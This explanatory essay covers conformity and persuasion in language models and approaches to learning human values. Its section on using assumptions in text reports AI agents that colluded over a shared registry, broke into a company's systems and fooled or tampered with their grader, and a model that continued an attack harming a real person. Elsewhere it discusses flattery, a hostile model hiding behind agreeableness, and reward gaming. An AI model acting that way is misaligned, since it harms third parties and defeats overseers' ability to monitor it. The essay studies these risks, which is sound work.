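In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. Psychologists distinguish following others because they may know better (*informational* influence) from following them to fit in (*normative* influence). Asch's task was so easy that most of the effect was probably normative.

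Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's conformity test for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to find out which words it used most often. Then they gave it a choice of words and told it that up to ten other participants had all picked one it had used less often.

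Ten other participants raised the rate at which the models chose the group's word by 49 percentage points if the models had sometimes written that word themselves. For words they had never written, the increase was 30 points if the meaning was close to that of their favourite word and zero if it was very different. Five participants had nearly as much effect as ten. For words the models had sometimes written, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

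This looks more like informational than normative influence, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a word odds of 1 to 4, and that seeing the group choose it multiplies those odds by 10. The odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the same evidence raises the probability only to about 0.1%. A model that gave every group the same moderate weight, and had no wish to fit in, would produce roughly this pattern. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could still lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

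Models may also have picked up some human weaknesses that make no sense for them. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three small models and GPT-4o try to convince one another of false facts. Even the best persuader struggled to succeed in half its attempts when the models chose their own methods, and GPT-4o was the hardest to convince. They then assigned the models 11 tactics, including flattery, conformity and appeals to authority, and no tactic worked best everywhere. When Llama 3.1 8B played both sides, stressing scarcity raised its success rate by 15%. Scarcity gives a model no reason to believe a claim about the world, so Llama may have copied a human reaction from text. But the instruction may also have led it to write better messages.

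Models are not necessarily more compliant than people in general. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models a questionnaire about how they would act in decisions such as negotiations. People's answers were more compliant than the models'. The researchers recruited only 20 people, though, and questionnaire answers may not match what a person or a model does when others disagree.

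He and colleagues also had models play Werewolf, a game in which a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them by discussion and voting. When roles were random, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The researchers think that a compliant manner helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves hide. Relatively compliant werewolves won 9 of 20 games in two arrangements, while persuasive werewolves won 2 of 20 in two others.

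The evidence about hiding is shaky. Judging by the scores for each company's models, the werewolves from one of the successful arrangements won only 4 of 20 games in another arrangement. The possibility still deserves more tests, because safety researchers who look for pushy or threatening language would miss a model that pursued a hostile goal by agreeing with everyone.

### Copied deference and trained deference

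Pretraining alone could teach a model to follow a group. In most writing, a claim that five people agree on is more likely to be true, and more likely to come up again, than one made by a single person. People also agree out of politeness, often enough that a model has to learn this to predict their conversations. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them even before training on ratings.

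Ratings can add to this tendency. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their beliefs to a correct one, so training on their preferences can reward flattery. Raters who dislike being contradicted would also discourage denial, and the CogManip results are consistent with both effects. Flattery was among the three most common strategies, and no model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues attribute the absence of denials to post-training.

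So deference probably comes from both pretraining and ratings, but we don't know how much each contributes. Post-training doesn't always increase it, since *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions were less likely than base models to go along with a majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested only post-trained models, but researchers could run the same fill-in-the-blank test on base models and their post-trained versions, once with a group that favours the other word and once with a user who does. If pretraining explains most of the effect, base models should yield to both about as much as post-trained ones do. If ratings explain most of it, post-training should increase deference to the user in particular, because the ratings measure users' approval.

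### Which gaps raise the risk

The lack of sympathy and guilt raises the risk most when someone else chooses the goal. A human salesman may refuse to sell a harmful product to a frightened widow because he would feel terrible, and his employer can't easily remove that feeling. If a model has no such feeling, its developer has to make it refuse, and CogManip suggests that developers have had uneven success. Human drives are also far from a complete safeguard, since people with normal consciences run scams too.

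Because language models lack innate spite, jealousy and ambition, they are plausibly less likely to manipulate people when nobody has given them a reason to. In the main experiments, however, models had a side to argue or an outcome to pursue, so the results show little about how often models manipulate people without an assigned purpose.

Models' weak perception may also give people some protection for now. A skilled salesman watches which product a customer's eyes return to, and a model that confuses head direction with eye direction would be bad at this. But all these experiments on persuasion took place in text. With a voice and a camera, a model could trigger many more of people's social priors and see how they reacted, and better gaze-reading would then make it more persuasive. An experiment could give the same model the same covert goal in text, by voice and on video, and count how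 many people it led to a choice that was bad for them in each case.

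## What the gaps mean for learning human values

If a model's behaviour depends heavily on the goal someone gives it, an obvious choice is the goal of doing what people want. Nobody can write out everything people want, so researchers hope that AI systems can infer it from people's behaviour, words and ratings, an approach called *value learning*. But the same behaviour can fit opposite desires, and a system can't choose between them without making assumptions about people. Infants seem to make such assumptions by ten months, but a machine has to get them from text, its designers or its training.

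### One choice, three explanations

A café offers Anna tea or coffee every morning, and she always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

| | Value of tea to Anna | Value of coffee to Anna | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes what she values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes what she values least |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever she values |

An assistant will bring her tea if it accepts the first explanation and coffee if it accepts the second. If the third is right, it doesn't matter which she gets.

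Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching her for longer won't help. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a *reward function*, which assigns values to what the person might do, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it comes with the right planner. All three explanations predict tea every morning, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and Bayes' rule becomes

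posterior odds = prior odds × 1

Observing Anna for a thousand mornings leaves the assistant's estimate of what she wants unchanged. Asking her which drink she wants doesn't settle the question either, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would name the drink she didn't want.

The assistant has no safe option. If it brings the wrong drink, Anna gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it flips a coin, her average loss is 1, whichever explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier, more general theorem that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

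When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple. The habit explanation is also very simple, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a value of zero for everything.

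A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program. If the realistic account were 100 bits (an invented figure) longer than the habit explanation, its prior odds relative to that explanation would be 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 to 10³⁰.

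Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra length but don't prove it. They point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Their point about opposites doesn't depend on the extra length, because even if the realistic account were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

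They also assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. A real learner has seen only some of her behaviour, and an account of what she wants might help it predict the rest. But the opposite account would make the same predictions. This would hardly matter in science, because *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that two theories with identical predictions are equally good for prediction. It matters for an assistant, which has to decide which drink to bring based on what she wants.

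### How people infer what others want

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these priors *normative assumptions*. An example would be the assumption that people usually pursue what they want and go wrong in certain typical ways.

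Human social priors may not need to be elaborate. Anna knows from experience that she usually reaches for a drink when she feels thirsty. If she assumes that other people work as she does, she can rule out the idea that they are all anti-rational. A machine without thirst, or anything like it, can't reason from its own case in this way.

Infants seem to use an assumption of this kind. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants judge how much someone values a goal by the effort it takes her to reach it. The underlying idea is

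utility = reward − cost

and an agent should act only if the reward is greater than the cost. The infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach a square but refuse to jump a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. If the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 (invented numbers), the square must be worth between 1 and 2 to the character and the triangle between 2 and 3.

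The character then stood between the two shapes on level ground. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle, as if they had expected it to choose the triangle. It had approached each shape equally often and shown the same emotion, so only the effort differed. The result held in two further experiments. One replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, to rule out a simple response to distance or speed. The other used gaps of different widths, so the character never had to go higher. Across all 80 infants, the averages were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds.

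Liu and colleagues also compared computer models of what infants might be doing, and only a model that combined effort and reward explained both these results and earlier ones. The infants had never seen the character choose between the two shapes, so they were doing more than remembering what it had done.

But the infants' looking times can't show that they thought the character *wanted* the triangle. An infant who thought the character was anti-rational, with all its costs and rewards reversed, would also have expected it to choose the triangle. The researchers prefer the ordinary interpretation because they share the assumption they are studying, and it is hard to see how they could avoid this.

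The experiment also doesn't show where the ability comes from. Ten-month-olds can't jump over barriers, but they have lifted their arms against gravity and watched other people exert themselves. Liu (2021), who led the study, later proposed that three-month-olds with no experience of reaching are unsure whether a reach is an intentional action that causes anything. If so, infants build the full inference partly from their own efforts, and perhaps also from an innate expectation that agents try to save effort.

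Many value-learning systems assume that people choose better options more often and err only at random. The Bayesian program that solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had a similar assumption built in. The assumption works for a shape on a grid, but people's errors aren't random. If a smoker kept failing to quit, a system with this assumption would assign a higher and higher probability to her wanting to smoke.

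### Using the assumptions in text

Text is an easy source of better assumptions. Novelists explain why their characters act as they do, and smokers write that they wish they could stop. A model that predicts such writing learns to describe Anna as someone who likes tea and the smoker as someone who wants to quit. Programmers would not have to list the ways people act against their own wishes, because writers have already described thousands of them.

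Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies in principle, because writing is behaviour too. Developers choose among interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well by taking words such as "want" in their ordinary sense and training the model to act accordingly. Taking words this way is a normative assumption, but people make it whenever they talk to each other, and text supplies most of the detail.

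Text can teach a model the social expectations it lacks about how behaviour relates to wants. Base models are good at predicting how people bargain, which suggests that text supplies many of these expectations. Post-training, however, can shift a model's predictions toward behaviour that people approve of. Researchers could test this by describing a society with invented customs and asking the model what its members want. If the model's answers differed from those of human readers, it would have learned common examples without the assumptions behind them.

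Text may not give a model a reason to act on this knowledge. Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised that continuing its attack would harm a real person, and continued anyway. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger incident from the same summer, during an evaluation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, each with a cybersecurity task, discovered that they could all reach the same software registry and used it as a message board. About 700 of them later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

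Fooling a grader requires some idea of what its designers are looking for, so these agents probably didn't lack knowledge. But some refused to take part or held back, and some helped other agents when they had nothing to gain. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired any of this behaviour.

Learning human values from text fails if models can say what people want but disregard it whenever it conflicts with a task. Mythos 5 did this in the replays, but Claude Opus 5.5 didn't.

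### Starting from mammalian values

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. They propose that an AI system start with an account of the mammalian values and learn the rest by observing people and studying their books and films. Their account uses seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven describe in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

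An account like this could break the tie between opposite explanations. When a mother comforts her crying baby, she may want the baby to be well, or she may be anti-rational and want it to suffer. If the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that mothers care about their babies, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after it sees her comfort the baby, which is what we want. None of the seven systems covers tea, but once the learner has seen that parents generally do what is good for their children, it could assume that people, including Anna, pursue their other wants in the same way.

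Sarma and Hay also expect that a better starting point would prevent accidents, because the system would need fewer examples. They imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it correctly works out that the pet is nutritious but misses what it means to the family. A robot that started with the idea of attachment might not have to learn what the pet means by making such a mistake.

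They suggest that shared basic values could also settle some conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. But many conflicts aren't like this. Two people may compete for the same job because their values are identical.

The proposal has not led to an experiment, and the evidence for it is uneven. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, acknowledge widespread concern about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced, and they started a project to choose studies worth repeating. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about parents and pets, so a list of seven emotions may add little to what they have already learned.

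Rage poses a further difficulty. A system should expect rage in people to avoid misunderstanding them, but it shouldn't feel rage or act on it. Sarma and Hay describe the mammalian values both as a first guess about people and as the system's own initial goals, but the first use is much safer.

To test the proposal fairly, researchers could give two copies of a model the same examples of people's choices, but give only one copy the mammalian starting point. If that copy needed as many examples as the other to predict what people want in new situations, the proposal would have failed to provide useful priors.

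### Building in social drives

Knowing exactly what people want wouldn't make a system care whether they get it. Byrnes hopes to understand the brain's social circuit well enough to program something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which make other people's welfare and good opinion rewarding. These rewards would supply the social drive he thinks models lack.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute, considers a broader version of the idea. Researchers would infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings, then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those that lead to aggression or power-seeking.

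Mineault and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because nobody told it when to stop. An AI with a drive to help others would want to avoid causing suffering. An AI whose drive weakens as it is satisfied, as hunger does, would gain less and less from each new paperclip. These effects are plausible but so far exist only in a thought experiment.

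Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only behaviour. Brain recordings would give researchers more evidence, but someone would still have to decide which brain signals count as wanting. For example, a cigarette may produce a strong reward signal in the brain of a smoker who sincerely wants to quit.

Human drives haven't made humans safe, which is an obvious objection to copying them. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selectively because people wage war, favour their own family, race or political side, and can be manipulated. How easy that would be depends on how the brain works. In Byrnes's sketch, the circuit that produces compassion also produces spite, because its "friendliness" value is negative for enemies. If programmers fixed that value at +1 for everyone, an enemy's suffering would bring a penalty instead of a reward.

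This change would remove the spite, but the system could still favour some people by treating them as more important. The change also depends on the part of the theory that Byrnes calls speculative. If friendliness isn't a separate quantity in the brain, removing the tribalism could damage the compassion.

A second objection is that a system could game the drive. People already game Sympathy Reward when they look away from someone who is suffering, and a capable system could go further by flattering or drugging people to make them seem happy. Sarma and colleagues compare this to addiction in animals. They suggest studying how susceptibility to addiction varies between species, and whether extra components could make simulated animals less susceptible.

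No one has reported an AI system with a working copy of the human social circuit. A modest first test could check whether an agent with such a copy helps a stranger when doing so leaves it worse off, including when it could get the same reward by disabling its own distress detector. If it disabled the detector, or helped only members of its own group, the copy would have the weaknesses of human drives as well as their strengths.

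### Learning from a caregiver

Children learn many of their values from people who praise and correct them, and they keep at least some of those values when nobody is there to praise them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates a simple version of this process. An agent in a grid of 25 squares learned to reach a green square, for which a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4. Each step forward reduced its total reward by 0.045. A four-step route therefore gave a total of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver was present, and −0.18 after it left.

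When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square. Another agent had trained a separate network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as rewards once the caregiver was gone. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It also kept learning in grids with five obstacles, although the caregiver had rewarded it only in grids with one.

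The method also worked for helping. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second character reached its goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent kept moving the boulder after the caregiver left, but only if it had the internal reward. Byrnes argues that nothing in a language model renews the concern it copies from text, and an internal reward of this kind might renew it.

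The internal reward has to be accurate, though. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned more and more internal reward while it reached the green square less often.

The caregiver also has to reward the right thing. A real caregiver might well praise the agent for moving the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the agent would then treat moving boulders as the goal instead of a way to help. This is the problem of Anna's tea again, because the same praise fits different values. The agent needs some prior about what caregivers usually care about, which a human child may have.

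Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's method makes the effects of a drive for approval last when nobody is watching. It doesn't create that drive, because they assume that the agent already values the caregiver's reward. Developers already do something similar when they train a reward model on people's ratings and use it to train a language model. The approach would fail if the internal reward kept rising in new situations while the people it was supposed to help became worse off.

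### How long does socialisation last?

Developers often follow training on good conduct with more training on tasks, which may undo the effects of the earlier training. Brennan and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of an agent that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule, such as an assistant that receives an urgent request for a document it should never share. They use the term *socialisation* for the process by which the agent learns from people's rewards how to resolve such conflicts.

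An agent that adds up the value of the task and the value of the rule using fixed weights will break any rule if the task is valuable enough. In the paper's main example, the weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule, and the rule is worth 2.5. The agent is then more likely than not to break the rule once the task is worth more than 2.98 × 2.5 / 2.18 ≈ 3.4.

A socialised agent instead keeps count of what people have rewarded in each situation:

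chance of breaking the rule = (1 + times that breaking it earned a reward) / (2 + times the situation has come up)

If people have rewarded it for obeying 100 times and never for breaking the rule, the chance is 1/102, or about 1%, however urgent the request. Suppose it then trains in a *sandbox*, an environment that rewards only finishing the task. Every round pushes it toward breaking the rule:

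| Times people rewarded obeying | Sandbox rounds until breaking the rule is as likely as obeying it | Sandbox rounds until it has probably broken the rule at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

More socialisation makes the agent's general tendency last proportionally longer, but it delays the first violation much less, because the small chance of a violation in each round adds up over many rounds. If the agent forgets old experience, so that each new round counts for a tenth of its current tendency, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse that tendency, however long people socialised the agent.

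Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. One network learned to predict which action people would reward and kept revisiting its old examples. It broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox rounds per situation. Networks of the same kind that saw only new examples broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds.

Designers could also give the agent a strong prior against breaking a particular rule, as if it had already seen people reward obedience thousands of times. When people never reward breaking the rule, an agent with a weak prior breaks it an average of 4.5 times in 139 encounters. A prior equivalent to 10,000 observations reduces that average to 0.014. But if the designers are wrong and people sometimes want an exception, the same prior makes the agent very slow to learn this.

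However, the model's measure of success, population growth, is questionable. If people reward finishing the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule 20% of the time, the population grows fastest when 80% of the copies finish the task and 20% obey. This mix protects the population because every copy faces the same outcome, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. But each copy then does what people reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Always finishing the task would raise that to 80%, which would be better for a person with one assistant.

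Socialisation also teaches whatever the environment rewards, good or bad, and the model of socialisation leaves out agents that deceive the people rewarding them. It supplies experience and a way to retain it, but no innate expectation or drive. Brennan and colleagues therefore propose a trial on a language model. Nobody has yet reported running it. The language model would learn from people's judgements when to put a rule ahead of a task, then train on tasks alone, with or without revisiting the earlier lessons. If it began to break the rules just as quickly either way, retaining old experience would not protect against this as it does in small networks.
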